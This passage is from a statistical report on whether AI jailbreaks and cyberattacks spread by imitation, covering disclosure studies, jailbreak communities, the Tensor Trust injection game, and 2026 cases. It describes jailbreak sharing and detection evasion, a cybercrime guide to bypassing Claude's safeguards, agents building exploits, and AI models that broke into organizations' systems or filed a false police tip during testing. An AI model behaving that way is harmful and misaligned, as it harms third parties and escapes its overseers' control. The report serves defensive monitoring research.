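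The fit improved as the list grew. The squared error in predicted attack counts was about a fifth lower with the NVD list than with no list. On the time-rescaling check, the NVD version passed comfortably (p = 0.17), the KEV version barely passed (0.051), and the Hackmageddon version barely failed (0.048). The likelihood also improved, but Boumezoued and colleagues' likelihood covers the publication dates as well as the attacks, so scores for different lists are not strictly comparable.

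They also used the fitted models to simulate the following year 10,000 times. All the versions imply an average of between 2,500 and 2,600 attacks, and Hackmageddon recorded 2,649. It is therefore hard to tell from the annual total which version is right.

The most useful result is that the branching ratio fell from 0.61 to 0.36 when the model included published flaws. Much of the apparent contagion was due to this outside influence, as in the earlier example of AI model releases. There is no reason to think that published flaws are the only such influence, so 0.36 may still be too high.

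### When defenders react

The second phase of the model begins when defenders respond, at a time ℓ. The intensity changes at once to

λ(ℓ) = α₀ · μ + α₁ · (λ(ℓ⁻) − μ)

where λ(ℓ⁻) is the intensity just before. Both α₀ and α₁ lie between 0 and 1. A low α₀ represents precautions that reduce spontaneous attacks, such as changing passwords, and a low α₁ represents quick patching, which weakens the lingering effect of past events. From then on, new publications have no effect, and each new attack can trigger fewer others than before.

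Boumezoued and colleagues did not fit this phase to data. They imagined an insurer that can help five clients a day and faces about seven attacks a day. If it responds on day three, reducing the baseline rate by a third keeps expected demand within its capacity, even if patching is no faster. Changing α₁ made little difference because the effect of past events fades within a day or so.

Much of that relief comes from assuming that publications stop having an effect, which alone lowers the long-run rate from 7 attacks a day to 3.8. No insurer can neutralize 49 new flaws a day, but the assumption fits a single jailbreak better, because a developer who blocks the method ends its effect.

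To estimate the second phase, researchers would need to know when each target became safe. The team considered using Log4j data, but the records did not show whether victims had installed the patch or suffered a second attack after doing so. The second phase could be easier to estimate for jailbreaks of a hosted model, because the developer knows when it changed its filters.

### Do attacks trigger attacks?

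*Multivariate Hawkes process for cyber insurance* (Bessy-Roland, Boumezoued and Hillairet, 2020), an earlier study by some of the same researchers, fitted a Hawkes model with cross-excitation to data breaches in the United States. The model had no term for published flaws. The study found that breaches excited one another in ways that depended on the type of breach and the target. A kernel with a delay before its peak fitted better than the exponential one.

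*Predicting Cyber-Attacks using the 'Hawkes' R Package*, a conference presentation by the same three researchers, gives some fitted values for an exponential kernel and the years 2010 to 2016. Dividing each jump in intensity by the rate at which it fades gives the branching ratios. For hacking and malware, the ratio is about 0.8 and the mean delay about 17 days, but the published figures are rounded so heavily that the ratio could be anywhere from 0.7 to 1. For theft and loss, the ratio is 0.39 and the mean delay half a day. Each hacking breach also triggered about 0.05 thefts or losses, while thefts and losses triggered almost no hacking breaches.

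When the researchers divided the breaches by sector instead, each healthcare breach triggered, on average, 0.36 others in healthcare and 0.07 in other businesses. Each business breach triggered 0.19 in business and 0.15 in healthcare.

The figure for theft and loss is unlikely to reflect contagion, because one clinic losing a laptop doesn't cause another to lose one the same day. The database dates each breach by when it was submitted, so reports submitted in batches seem a likelier explanation. The figure for hacking comes from a slow kernel and a constant baseline, so it may partly reflect a gradual change in the number of breaches. The model's forecasts for 2017 were good for hacking but poor for theft and loss. The researchers attributed the poor forecasts to a clear downward trend that they had left out of the model.

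Baldwin, Gheyas and colleagues, in *Contagion in Cybersecurity Attacks*, reported strong evidence of contagion among attacks on ten internet services from 2003 to 2011. Attacks on secure web servers and on SSH, which people use to log in to computers remotely, signalled more attacks on other services. This is useful to people defending networks, but it doesn't show that one attack led to another, because a single attacker trying several services in turn would produce the same pattern.

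Alerts from a university network give the Hawkes model less support. *Predicting Tail-Risk Escalation in IDS Alert Time Series* covers 251 million alerts from 120 sensors over two months. In its Hawkes models, self-excitation faded at longer intervals and did not carry over from alerts of one severity to alerts of another. The models also could not forecast extreme surges well enough, so the researchers switched to a machine-learning model that used the recent level, volatility and direction of the alert rate. It predicted surges with about 91% accuracy. Bursts can evidently be predicted without a model in which one attack causes the next.

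Some cyberattacks directly cause others, as when a computer worm copies itself from one machine to the next. *Modeling and Pricing Cyber Insurance* (Awiszus, Knispel and colleagues, 2022) calls this kind of risk systemic. It uses "systematic" for the risk that many firms suffer at once because they share a weakness, such as the same faulty software. An insurer could lose the same amount either way, but isolating infected machines stops a worm and does not protect firms that merely run the same program.

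In their breach study, Bessy-Roland and colleagues found that the number of breaches in one period was correlated with the number in the next. Awiszus and colleagues also cite this study, but they treat the correlation as a further reason to use a Cox process, in which the rate of attacks varies randomly without any contagion. Hawkes had pointed out in 1971 that such correlations are consistent with either contagion or a randomly varying rate.

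*A stochastic Gordon-Loeb model for optimal cybersecurity investment under clustered attacks* (Callegaro, Fontana and colleagues, 2025) cites the studies of internet services, breaches and published flaws as strong support for Hawkes models of cyberattacks. The studies strongly support clustering, and a constant-rate Poisson model is clearly wrong, but support for contagion is much weaker outside cases like worms. In one of the paper's examples of a burst, the discovery of a flaw is a common cause of the attacks that follow.

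### Attacks before and after disclosure

The claim that publication triggers attacks has better evidence, because researchers can compare attacks on a single flaw before and after it became public. However, the earlier attacks are harder to detect. Much security software detects an attack by its signature, a pattern typical of that attack, and it is hard to write a signature for a flaw that no defender knows about.

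Suppose attackers exploit a flaw 100 times a week, both before and after its publication. Defenders notice 2% of the attacks beforehand and 60% afterwards. Recorded attacks rise from 2 to 60 a week only because defenders notice more of them.

Better detection can also look like contagion. When one company discovers a break-in, investigators share what to look for, and other companies search their own systems and find break-ins too. The discoveries trigger one another, but the attacks may all be months old. In Hackmageddon, the number of attacks with a CVE identifier rose sharply between 2020 and 2021. Boumezoued and colleagues suggest that hackers were more active during the pandemic, but also that defenders were more vigilant and more often traced an attack to a particular flaw.

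Bilge and Dumitraş partly solved the problem in *Before We Knew It* (2012), a study of zero-day attacks, which exploit a flaw before its public disclosure. They had records of the files downloaded on 11 million computers, including files not yet recognized as malicious. Once security firms identified a malicious file, the researchers could look up when it had first appeared. They found 18 flaws that attackers had exploited before disclosure, 11 of which had not been known to be used in zero-day attacks. The attacks went on for an average of 312 days before disclosure. After disclosure, their volume grew by as much as 100,000 times.

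The researchers searched old and new records for the same files, so better detection explains less of this increase than it would in a count of alerts. It could still explain some, because the search misses files that no security firm ever identified, and those are probably the rare, carefully targeted ones from before disclosure. The factor of 100,000 is the top of the range, not a typical value, but an increase that large is hard to attribute to detection alone. AI developers could use the same method by running a new jailbreak detector over stored conversations from before the jailbreak became public, where their privacy rules allow it.

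*Does Information Security Attack Frequency Increase with Vulnerability Disclosure?* (Arora, Nandkumar and Telang, 2006) separated the disclosure of a flaw from the release of its patch by comparing attacks on secret flaws, public flaws without a patch and public flaws with one. Flaws with a patch attracted the most attacks on average. When a patch revealed a secret flaw, attacks spiked and then gradually declined, but when the flaw was already public, the patch reduced attacks. Attackers can learn from a patch what was wrong with the old version and use that against anyone who hasn't updated.

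Arora, Krishnan and colleagues (2010) found that disclosure also affects software makers, raising the chance that they release a patch at any given moment by nearly two and a half times. Both studies describe the software industry of the early 2000s, before automatic updates were common, so their numbers should not be applied to AI companies.

Most published flaws lead to no known attack. The KEV catalog had 175 flaws for 2021, about 1% of the 17,829 on the NVD list. Attackers presumably chose the useful flaws, so attacks can rise sharply after some disclosures even if most have no effect. The same is probably true of jailbreaks. A method that gets one trivial answer from one chatbot won't attract many imitators, even if its inventor describes it carefully.

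### The shrinking time to exploit

Attackers now exploit published flaws sooner. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI-Enabled Adversaries Compress Time-to-Exploit Following Vulnerability Disclosure*, the security company Rapid7 found that the median time from a flaw's publication to its listing in the KEV catalog fell from 8.5 days to 5, and the mean fell from 61 days to 28.5. The mean is much higher than the median because some flaws enter the catalog only months after publication.

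Rapid7 says that AI and automation helped attackers speed up in 2025, but these figures can't show how much of the change was due to AI. They also measure when CISA listed a flaw, which may be well after the first attack, so part of the drop could come from CISA listing flaws faster. The same catalog includes flaws in AI software, such as one in Langflow, a tool for building AI agents, which CISA added in May 2025, about four weeks after the flaw was published.

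AI could plausibly speed up the attacks that follow a patch, because it shortens work that attackers were already doing by hand. Anthropic's *Preparing your security program for AI-accelerated offense* (2026) says that AI models excel at the kind of mechanical analysis needed to work backwards from a patch to an exploit. It warns that exploits can appear within hours of a patch and recommends patching internet-facing systems within 24 hours of an exploit becoming available. Anthropic sells such models, but its advice fits the spike in attacks that Arora, Nandkumar and Telang found after patches for secret flaws.

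*Dynamic Attack Surfaces* (Cosandal, Etcibasi and colleagues, 2026) cites a report of a 2026 campaign in which an attacker used hundreds of AI agents to develop, test and run exploits against recently disclosed flaws in PaperCut, a print-management program. The agents first took control of a real system in under four hours, and the campaign compromised at least 440 installations in 48 countries. Counting these break-ins as separate events would inflate the branching ratio because they all belonged to one campaign. Counting a prolific jailbreak author's variants separately would inflate it in the same way.

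Cosandal and colleagues also offer a theoretical model of the race between attackers and defenders, but they have not fitted it to data. In one version, attackers find a flaw independently at a steady rate, and each active attacker attracts others before exploiting the flaw and leaving. Meanwhile, defenders must discover the flaw and then patch it, and each step takes a random amount of time.

An invented example shows how sensitive the outcome is. On average, a new attacker independently finds the flaw every ten days and stays for two days. Defenders take an average of five days to discover the flaw and another five to patch it, including time in the queue.

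| New attackers that each active attacker attracts per day | Average number attracted before leaving | Expected exploits before the patch |
|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 1.2 | 10 |
| 0.65 | 1.3 | 30 |
| 0.69 | 1.38 | 550 |
| 0.70 | 1.4 | Infinite |

The middle column works like a branching ratio. It is above 1 in every row, so the total stays finite in the first three rows only because the flaw gets patched. In the last row, the number of attackers grows by 20% a day, and the chance that the flaw is still open falls at the same rate. Most flaws would still be exploited only a few times, but the rare ones that stayed open for a very long time would attract so many attackers that the average number of exploits is infinite.

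Faster patching alone would not help in the last row, because the defenders would still take too long to discover the flaw. Cosandal and colleagues give an example in which AI strengthens attack and defence by the same factor and the expected number of exploits still becomes infinite, because discovery falls behind. An AI developer could have the same problem with a jailbreak that spreads in a private group, since it could be slow to learn of the method even if it may be able to block it within a day of hearing about it.

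## How jailbreak prompts have spread between online communities

People often post jailbreaks as complete texts, with a date and an account name, so researchers can trace the wording from one community to the next. They can rarely do this with a software attack.

### The prompts of 2023

The most detailed record, from Shen and colleagues, ends in December 2023, so it is now historical. On the one website that required users to name the model a jailbreak was for, about 90% of the jailbreaks were for GPT-3.5.

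The researchers collected 15,140 prompts from 14 sources: three Reddit forums, six Discord servers (chat communities that people join through an invitation link), three prompt-sharing websites and two published datasets. They classified 1,405 as jailbreaks, mainly based on tags that users had given the prompts.

To sort the jailbreaks into families, the researchers counted the single-character changes needed to turn one prompt into another. Turning "kitten" into "sitting" takes three changes, and the longer word has seven letters, so their similarity on the usual scale is 4/7, or 0.57. The researchers linked every pair of prompts with a similarity above 0.5, then used an algorithm to find groups with many links inside them and few to other groups. Two short words can pass that threshold by accident, but the jailbreak prompts averaged 555 tokens (words or pieces of words), and a match at that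 length is good evidence of copying.

Families of jailbreak prompts usually appeared first on Reddit or Discord and reached the websites an average of 23 days later. The earliest large family appeared in one Reddit forum on 8 January 2023. About a month later, its variants began appearing in other Reddit forums and on Discord. It stopped spreading after October, possibly because OpenAI kept patching its models.

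The 23-day figure is only a rough guide. The sample covered six Discord servers and three websites, so a family may have reached other sites sooner, or come to the websites from a source outside the sample. The order also changed during the year. From September 2023, websites supplied more than three quarters of the new jailbreak prompts, and two of the newest large families appeared on only one website.

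One family of jailbreak prompts that began on Discord in April 2023 took 109 days to reach websites and 142 days to reach Reddit. Its users had asked one another not to post the prompts on public platforms, to avoid detection, and Shen and colleagues think the delay may have been intentional. These requests seem to have kept the prompts off those platforms for months, although this is one case, and families that started on Discord generally spread more slowly.

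Some of the apparent spread between communities came from one person posting in several of them. The most prolific account posted 36 jailbreak prompts on three Discord servers over 250 days, and moved from GPT-3.5 to newer models as they came out. In all, 28 accounts remained active for more than 100 days. They posted an average of nine jailbreaks each, and together accounted for about 18% of the total.

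### Later monitoring and a simulated series

*PrompTrend* (Gasmi, Guesmi and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that monitors Reddit, Discord, X, security forums and GitHub, a site where programmers share code. The system searches each platform hourly for 127 terms associated with security flaws, then uses a language model to judge whether the posts are relevant. From January to May 2025 it found 352 candidates, which the researchers reduced to 198 distinct prompts. Of these, 85 (42.9%) came from Discord, 62 from Reddit, 36 from GitHub and 15 from the forums.

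The paper calls the Discord prompts "first-seen" there and describes Discord as the place where people develop jailbreaks that later move elsewhere. That may be true, but the data are a snapshot, and the researchers did not measure movement between platforms. Their diagram of a jailbreak travelling from forums to Reddit is hypothetical. Discord's large share could mean that its users post more, or that the system had better access to it. The researchers also removed near-duplicates, which was sensible for testing the prompts, but a study of spread would need those copies.

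Gasmi and colleagues then tried the prompts on nine commercial models, rewriting each one in 71 ways. Only about 2% of attempts produced harmful content, from 0.6% for GPT-4.5 to 4.1% for Claude 4 Sonnet. Prompts from Discord succeeded most often, at 2.8%. These rates are uncertain, because another part of the paper reports rates of 11% to 17% for a smaller set of tests and doesn't explain the difference. Some of the rewriting may also have broken prompts that worked as posted.

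Community prompts did much better in 2023. Shen and colleagues tested 55 prompts, five from each of the 11 largest families, and the prompts succeeded on GPT-3.5 about 69% of the time. The two tests used different questions and different rules for choosing prompts, so comparing them doesn't measure the drop precisely, but the drop is too large for those differences to be the most likely explanation. Even a 2% success rate can be enough for a patient user. If the tries were independent, 50 of them would give a 64% chance of at least one success.

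In *JAILBREAKSOVERTIME*, Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) studied whether software that detects jailbreaks gets worse as jailbreaks change. Privacy rules kept them from using AI companies' real traffic, so they used 188 archived copies of a website where people had voted on jailbreaks. The copies covered 76 jailbreaks from February to December 2023, and the team simulated users making ten choices a day among them. On average, half the choices came from simulated novices, who tended to pick the jailbreaks with the most net votes, and half from simulated experienced users, who preferred those gaining votes fastest.

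In the resulting series of 3,000 choices, one prompt after another becomes dominant and then declines. The researchers added 900 jailbreaks that people had actually posted, taken from Shen and colleagues' collection and relabelled.

The series is simulated rather than recorded from attacks, and it is unsuitable for fitting a Hawkes model. It has ten events every day, so it can't show a surge. The researchers also treated the day a prompt had the most net votes as its first day and discarded earlier votes, which removes the initial rise, where imitation would be easiest to see. They assumed that popular prompts attract users, so the series isn't evidence of this.

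The series is much better suited to testing detectors. A detector that Piet and colleagues trained on the first month of data missed 0.2% of jailbreaks at first and 5.5% nine months later. Retraining it weekly on its own predictions was enough to keep up with new jailbreaks, which suggests that they resembled recent ones. That would make sense if people were adapting one another's prompts, although repeatedly sampling the same 76 texts also makes change look gradual.

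### Chat logs and underground forums

Posts show which jailbreaks people share, but measuring use requires conversation logs. *Mass-Scale Analysis of In-the-Wild Conversations Reveals Complexity Bounds on LLM Jailbreaking* covers 2,224,629 conversations and labels 110,229 of them, or 5%, as jailbreak attempts and 36,288 of those as successful. But it defines an attempt as a toxic message from the user and a success as a toxic reply to such a message. The count of attempts therefore includes people who merely swear at a chatbot, and may miss people who paste in a well-known jailbreak that is politely worded.

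Piet and colleagues searched part of WildChat, one of the same collections, for jailbreaks that would work with many requests. They found 54 in about 19,700 chats, or 0.3%. They read only the chats whose prompts drew a toxic answer from another model, so they probably missed some. Neither study measured how many people used the same prompt.

The toxicity of users' messages in WildChat stayed roughly level over time, while the toxicity of the model's replies fell in June 2023, apparently because of a model update. If more and more ordinary users had been copying jailbreaks, their messages should have become more toxic. The level trend is only weak evidence against growing imitation, however, because toxicity is loosely related to jailbreaking.

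Criminals discuss jailbreaks on their own forums. For *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?*, Hughes, Collier and Thomas (2026) ran a keyword search on a large archive of posts from underground sites. They found 97,895 threads with possible links to AI from November 2022 to December 2025, and 175,290 when they extended the search to July 2026. Up to the end of 2025, none of the 11 AI topics they tracked had more than 100 threads in a month. The true topic counts are higher, because their sorting algorithm left many threads without a topic, including 44% of those on a set of AI boards.

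Over time, forum discussion shifted from products advertised as jailbroken models to methods for jailbreaking mainstream models. From late 2024, members complained that working methods were hard to find and usually lasted a few days or a week. If prompts spread at the same pace as in 2023, such a prompt would have stopped working about two weeks before it reached the websites. Many members turned to well-known jailbreaks for downloaded models, which are less capable but don't change.

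Hughes and colleagues found little sign that any of this had given criminals new technical abilities. An earlier study of 160 forum threads, which they cite, also found mostly attempts to jailbreak or adopt mainstream tools. Successful criminals may have reasons to keep quiet, but Hughes and colleagues argue that anyone with a working method would also want prestige and sales.

### Estimating the influence of one platform on another

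If the same prompt appears on Discord, then Reddit, then a website, it may have spread in that order, or someone may have copied it to the website directly from Discord. Models of cross-excitation, in which events in one place raise the rate of events in another, can estimate the probability of each path. Nobody seems to have applied them to jailbreaks, but there is a good example to follow.

Zannettou, Caulfield and colleagues (2018), in *On the Origins of Memes by Means of Fringe Web Communities*, studied memes, pictures that people copy and alter much as they do jailbreak prompts. They gathered 160 million images posted between July 2016 and July 2017. Software gave each image a fingerprint that changes little when someone edits the picture, then grouped similar fingerprints into clusters. The researchers kept about 12,600 clusters that matched known memes and contained 3.1 million posts.

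They fitted a separate Hawkes model to each cluster, with five communities: Twitter, Gab, 4chan's politics board /pol/, the pro-Trump Reddit forum The_Donald, and the rest of Reddit. For community k the intensity is

λₖ(t) = μₖ + Σⱼ Σᵢ wⱼₖ · gⱼₖ(t − tⱼᵢ)

The sums run over every community j, including k, and every earlier post i in j, made at time tⱼᵢ. The function g spreads the effect of a post over time, and the weight wⱼₖ is the branching ratio from j to k. *A Quantitative Approach to Understanding Online Antisemitism* (2018) applies the same method to a single meme.

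The fitted model can then be used to estimate the probability that a post's chain began in a given community. Suppose someone posts a jailbreak on a website when the website's intensity is 0.10 posts a day. Of this, 0.02 is the website's own baseline, 0.03 comes from an earlier Discord post and 0.05 from an earlier Reddit post. The direct cause is then the Discord post with a probability of 30% and the Reddit post with a probability of 50%. Suppose also that the Reddit post had a 60% chance of coming from Discord and a 40% chance of starting on Reddit. The probability that the chain began on Discord is 0.30 + 0.50 × 0.60, or 60%. The probability that it began on Reddit is 0.50 × 0.40, or 20%, even though the Reddit post was the most likely direct cause.

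Zannettou and colleagues found that 100 meme posts on The_Donald led to about 46 posts in the other four communities, while 100 on /pol/ led to only about four. But /pol/ had 19 times as many meme posts, so it led to more posts on the rest of Reddit, about 22,500 compared with 12,300 for The_Donald. Someone deciding which jailbreak forum to monitor would want both the rate per post and the total, because a small forum whose prompts often spread may be easier to watch than a huge one whose prompts mostly don't.

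The paper's claim that its method makes it possible to assess causality is too strong. Meme posts on /pol/ and Reddit both peaked around the 2016 US election. When a model assumes a steady baseline, a common cause like the election can look like one community influencing the other.

Leaving out a community causes a similar error. Suppose a prompt appears on a private Discord server, a Reddit user copies it to Reddit two days later, and three days after that someone copies it from Discord to a website. Without data from the server, the model would probably attribute the website's copy to Reddit. This is a serious problem for studying jailbreaks because Discord is an important source and researchers can't enter every server.

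The method should work with text, since *Soros, Child Sacrifices, and 5G* (2021) applied it to conspiracy claims, with one model per claim. The harder problem is the small amount of data. Zannettou and colleagues had an average of 250 posts per cluster, whereas Shen and colleagues had an average of 11 prompts per family, and most families were smaller. Even with three platforms, the model must estimate nine weights, one for each platform's influence on itself and on each of the others. A study of jailbreaks would have to assume that all families share the same weights, which is doubtful when the users of one family were trying to keep it secret. It would also need to include release and patch dates in the baseline and count only one event per account in each family.

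### Whether copying adds attacks

Even a perfect model of posts would not show whether people who copy a jailbreak would have done nothing if they had not seen it. The best evidence on this question comes from Tensor Trust, an online game. Players write instructions for a language model that guards a virtual bank account, and try to break into other players' accounts by sending text to their models. This is prompt injection, in which an input gets a model to set aside its instructions, and it is closely related to jailbreaking. Every player could read the full text of each attack on their account and see whether it had worked.

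*What Victims Take Away* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) analyzed all 563,349 attack records from June 2023 to February 2024. It compared each attack a player received with up to five texts that other players had sent to similar accounts in the previous day but that this player never received. Within a week, players reused 10% of the attacks that had beaten them and 0.03% of the comparison texts. Four fifths of the reuse over two weeks came on the first day.

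Players almost never used the attacker's other texts, which suggests they learned the attacks by reading the log. If they had learned them by talking to the attacker, they should have picked up the other texts too. This is probably close to the best evidence of imitation that records alone can provide.

Players were selective about what they copied. They reused 0.7% of failed attacks. Even when the model began by granting access but then said more, which the game scored as a failure, they reused only 1% of the attacks. Of the owners who returned within a week of a successful attack on them, 78% changed their instructions or other settings, and 45% used that attack or a close variant on somebody else.

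But while receiving a text that worked changed which text players used, it did not lead more of them to attack. Players were no more likely to attack someone in the week after a successful attack on them than in the week after a failed one (the difference was 0.07 percentage points, with a standard error of 0.32). Of the 3,244 players who attacked others, only six made their first attack with a text they had received.

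Attackers had received the text before first using it in 8.9% of the attacks Chen and colleagues could classify, and in 23.2% of the successful ones. These figures measure copying and should not be read as branching ratios of 0.09 and 0.23. The branching ratio is the share of events that were triggered, meaning they would not have happened without an earlier one, and most of these players would have attacked anyway.

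In 18% of the cases where a player adopted a text received from another player, the sender had also received it from someone else. Each copier therefore passed a text on to an average of about 0.18 further copiers. This ratio comes closer to measuring how many extra attacks each attack triggers, but it counts new users of a text rather than attacks. The longest chain of copying ran through seven players.

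Copying may still have added successes. Texts that players had received worked 16.4% of the time, compared with 4.1% for texts they were the first to use. If the copied attacks had worked only 4.1% of the time, there would have been about 3,300 fewer successful break-ins, or roughly one in six. This estimate is probably too high, because players who copied were unusually active and might have found another attack that worked. The result suggests that a published jailbreak prompt could raise the number of successes even if the number of attempts stays the same.

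Real jailbreaks differ in how much harm they can do when they work. Piet and colleagues reviewed 2,674 supposed jailbreaks from the public version of Shen and colleagues' data and set aside 1,036 as long scenarios, most of them apparently meant to produce explicit stories. Someone who copies one of these may cause no harm, and we can't tell from the text alone what they did with the answer.

The game also can't show whether publicity attracts newcomers, because all the players had already signed up to attack and defend accounts, unlike the strangers who flocked to the car dealer's chatbot.

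## Case reports and incident databases for AI misuse

To study how publicity affects people outside a game like Tensor Trust, researchers have to use case reports and incident databases. People with a stake in the case often write the reports, and volunteers or programs compile the databases from the news. A few cases from 2026 are dated well enough for researchers to compare imitation with the other explanations.

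### Fable 5 in June and July 2026

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released two versions of the same model. Claude Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the public, while Claude Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to trusted partners for defending computer systems. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) and news reports give most of this sequence:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Fable 5 |
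| By 11 June | First public claims of jailbreaks |
| 12 June | The US government imposes export controls, and Anthropic suspends both models for all users |
| 26 June | The government lets some US organizations use Mythos 5 again |
| 30 June | The government lifts the controls |
| 1 July | Fable 5 returns with a new filter |
| 4 July | A news site reports a new jailbreak claim |

The controls barred foreign nationals from using either model. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it blocked all users. According to Anthropic, the government acted after learning of a report by Amazon researchers, who had got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and write code showing how to exploit one of them.

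The release explains the first public claims well enough, particularly since Anthropic had made the model a more attractive target by presenting it as unusually well defended. Some of the people making these claims may have copied others, but we can't tell from the dates alone.

Nothing suggests that the Amazon researchers were imitating anyone. They gave the same code to Fable 5, Mythos and the less capable Claude model Opus, which looks like a planned comparison. Their report did lead to the government's order, but that order ended all jailbreaking of Fable 5 for more than two weeks.

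The July claim is the best candidate for imitation, because the order had made Fable 5 famous for jailbreaks that could worry a government. But Fable 5's return was also a second release, with a new filter to bypass, and Anthropic announced a programme through which researchers could submit jailbreaks. Both gave people a reason to look for jailbreaks even if they had ignored the news.

The jailbreak claimed in July probably did not copy Amazon's technique, which Anthropic said its new filter blocked in over 99% of cases. Red Hot Cyber's *Fable 5 Hacked Again After 48 Hours* (2026) attributes the claim to the security researcher Vitto Rivabella, who described a long effort with partial success. The output included disinformation, whereas Amazon's researchers had obtained information about software flaws. If anything spread from one case to the other, it was the idea or the motive.

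A statistical model that ignored the suspension would give misleading results. Suppose an analyst records six jailbreak claims in the 26 days from 9 June to 4 July, all on the eight days when Fable 5 was available for at least part of the day. If claims were equally likely on every day, the probability of all six falling on those eight days would be (8/26)⁶, or less than one in a thousand. The analyst would find strong clustering and might attribute it to imitation, although nobody could have jailbroken the model on the other 18 days.

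The Amazon finding may not belong in a count of jailbreaks, although the government took it seriously enough to restrict a commercial model. Willison (2026), in *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, quotes the security expert Kate Moussouris, who denied that the researchers had bypassed any guardrail. She argued that the prompts worked because they were ordinary defensive requests, and that removing a model's ability to answer them would make it worse at fixing bugs.

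Anthropic's position was somewhere in between. On the day of the order, its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* described a potential jailbreak that was narrow and not universal. By 30 June the company called it a borderline case. Anthropic sets its filters to block some requests that are probably harmless so that fewer harmful ones get through. In its view, the technique had got past this safety margin without reaching anything dangerous. Every other model it tested, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same exploit demonstration. Anthropic had an interest in that result, but Moussouris, who is outside the company, reached a similar conclusion.

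Whether to count a borderline case depends on what the safeguards were meant to prevent. The filter was meant to block such requests, but only as a precaution against more dangerous ones, so either counting the case or excluding it is defensible. A researcher should choose a rule before counting, because with so few events a single borderline case can change the result.

### A forum guide that became a product

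On 13 March 2026, a new member of a Russian-language cybercrime forum called Trim posted a detailed guide to bypassing the safeguards of Claude Opus. Another member replied that the methods worked. On 21 June, Trim advertised an automated service, built around Claude Opus 4.8, that scans websites for weaknesses, and offered free access to the first fifty testers. *How One Threat Actor Turned Frontier AI Into an Offensive Platform* (Maor, 2026), published by the security company Cato Networks on 21 July, describes these events. Dating the case by the report's publication would place it 130 days after the guide and a month after the advertisement.

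Only the reply might be imitation, and only if its author tried the methods after reading about them. The guide and the product came from one person, so the product is a continuation of the guide. Trim also claimed that the service used material leaked from Fable 5, which Anthropic had suspended nine days earlier. That would link the two cases, but the claim comes from an advertisement.

Maor concludes that the whole criminal underground is beginning to follow Trim's blueprint, but one confirming reply is little evidence for this. In the much larger collection that Hughes and colleagues studied, forum members complained that working methods were hard to find. The weaker claim that Trim is not alone has better support, since Check Point Research (2026) describes platforms that sell criminals attack tools with the jailbreak already built in. The platforms' operators may have copied one another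 or noticed the same demand independently.

The number of events in this case depends almost entirely on what counts as an event. If all fifty testers joined and each scanned ten websites, a database could record one guide, one product, fifty users or 500 scans. The testers would have learned of the service from Trim's post, so publicity would have affected how they worked. But they were already reading a cybercrime forum, and many would probably have scanned those websites with another tool anyway.

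### Grok images on X

The wave of sexualized images on the social network X around New Year 2026 was far larger, and imitation probably played a big part in it. Users asked Grok, the chatbot built into X, to undress people in photographs that others had posted. The requests and results were public, so other users could see what to ask for and that it worked. Grok often complied with plain requests, so most of this was misuse without jailbreaking.

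The Quint, an Indian news site, searched X for the start of the trend. The first recent successful request it found was from 17 December 2025. Requests increased on 27 December, when one user made several, and by 30 December Grok had received hundreds.

The New York Times (2026) used data from an analytics company to count the images of all kinds that Grok posted on X. Grok posted 311,762 images in the nine days before a set of posts by Elon Musk, who owns X, and more than 4.4 million from 31 December to 8 January. The daily average rose from about 35,000 to about 490,000.

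Estimates of how many of the images were sexualized differ. Bloomberg's *Musk’s Grok AI Generated Thousands of Undressed Images Per Hour* (2026) reported a count by the researcher Genevieve Oh of about 6,700 an hour, or 160,000 in total, on one day in early January. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a British non-profit, estimated 3 million over 11 days, or about 270,000 a day. The Center extrapolated from a random sample of 20,000 of the 4.6 million images from that period, according to Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*.

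With a sample that large, the random error in the total is only about 1%, so the two estimates probably differ because they cover different days and define a sexualized image differently. The Center's estimate of 23,000 images of children is less precise because it is based on only about 100 sampled images.

The slow start suggests that users were copying one another in December. Musk's posts could have had a different effect, because a person with a huge audience can prompt many people at once. In a Hawkes model, his posts would be an outside influence, like the published software flaws in Boumezoued and colleagues' study.

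Leaving that influence out would greatly exaggerate how much users copied one another. Suppose there were 300 requests on 30 December and 160,000 on 5 January, and that imitators acted after a day on average. When the branching ratio n is above 1, the expected rate grows in proportion to exp((n − 1) · t), with t in days. Multiplying the rate by 533 in six days requires

n = 1 + ln(533)/6 ≈ 2.05

A model that includes a term for Musk's posts could fit the same increase with a branching ratio well below 1, because the posts would account for most of it.

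Any change X made to its image tool in those days could also be an explanation, as could the holidays, when people had more free time. Having millions of images isn't enough to rule these out, because there was only one set of posts by Musk from which to estimate an effect.

The decline mostly reflects X's restrictions on image creation. On 8 January X limited image creation to users who paid for certain features, and the number of images fell significantly. About a week later it said it would block requests for revealing pictures of real people, and Grok then did not respond to most such requests on X. Someone fitting an epidemic model to the daily counts could mistake the effect of these restrictions for a shortage of new imitators.

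### Disclosures after the Hugging Face incident

The best example of reports prompting more reports is a series of company disclosures in the summer and autumn of 2026 about AI models that had broken into or interfered with other people's computer systems during testing and training. Databases record these incidents alongside misuse, although they were not misuse because nobody had set out to cause harm.

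On 16 July Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, announced that it had detected an autonomous cyberattack, according to AI Safety Newsletter's *Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic*. On 21 July OpenAI revealed that its own models had carried it out. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) says this disclosure prompted Anthropic to review its own records. The review began on 23 July and covered 141,006 test runs. In six of them, Claude models had broken into the systems of three organizations. Anthropic published its findings on 30 July and encouraged other developers to conduct similar reviews.

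More disclosures followed. The dates below come mostly from *A timeline of developments in AI safety* (Ortutay, 2026), which the Associated Press published in September, and from ABC News' updated version under the same title (2026).

| Event | When it happened | When it became public |
|---|---|---|
| Claude models break into three organizations | From April | 30 July |
| Google's Gemini hacks three companies | May | 18 September |
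| AI agents try to hack a Canadian government website | 28 May and 9 June | By 10 October |
| An OpenAI agent enters an Australian health statistics portal | 18 June | 24 September |
| Claude submits a false tip to a Philadelphia police website | 18 July | By 10 October |

Most of the incidents in the table happened before the Hugging Face announcement, so the publicity can't have caused them. The false tip in Philadelphia came two days after the announcement, but Claude sent it during an exercise on randomly selected web pages, and there is no reason to think the news influenced it.

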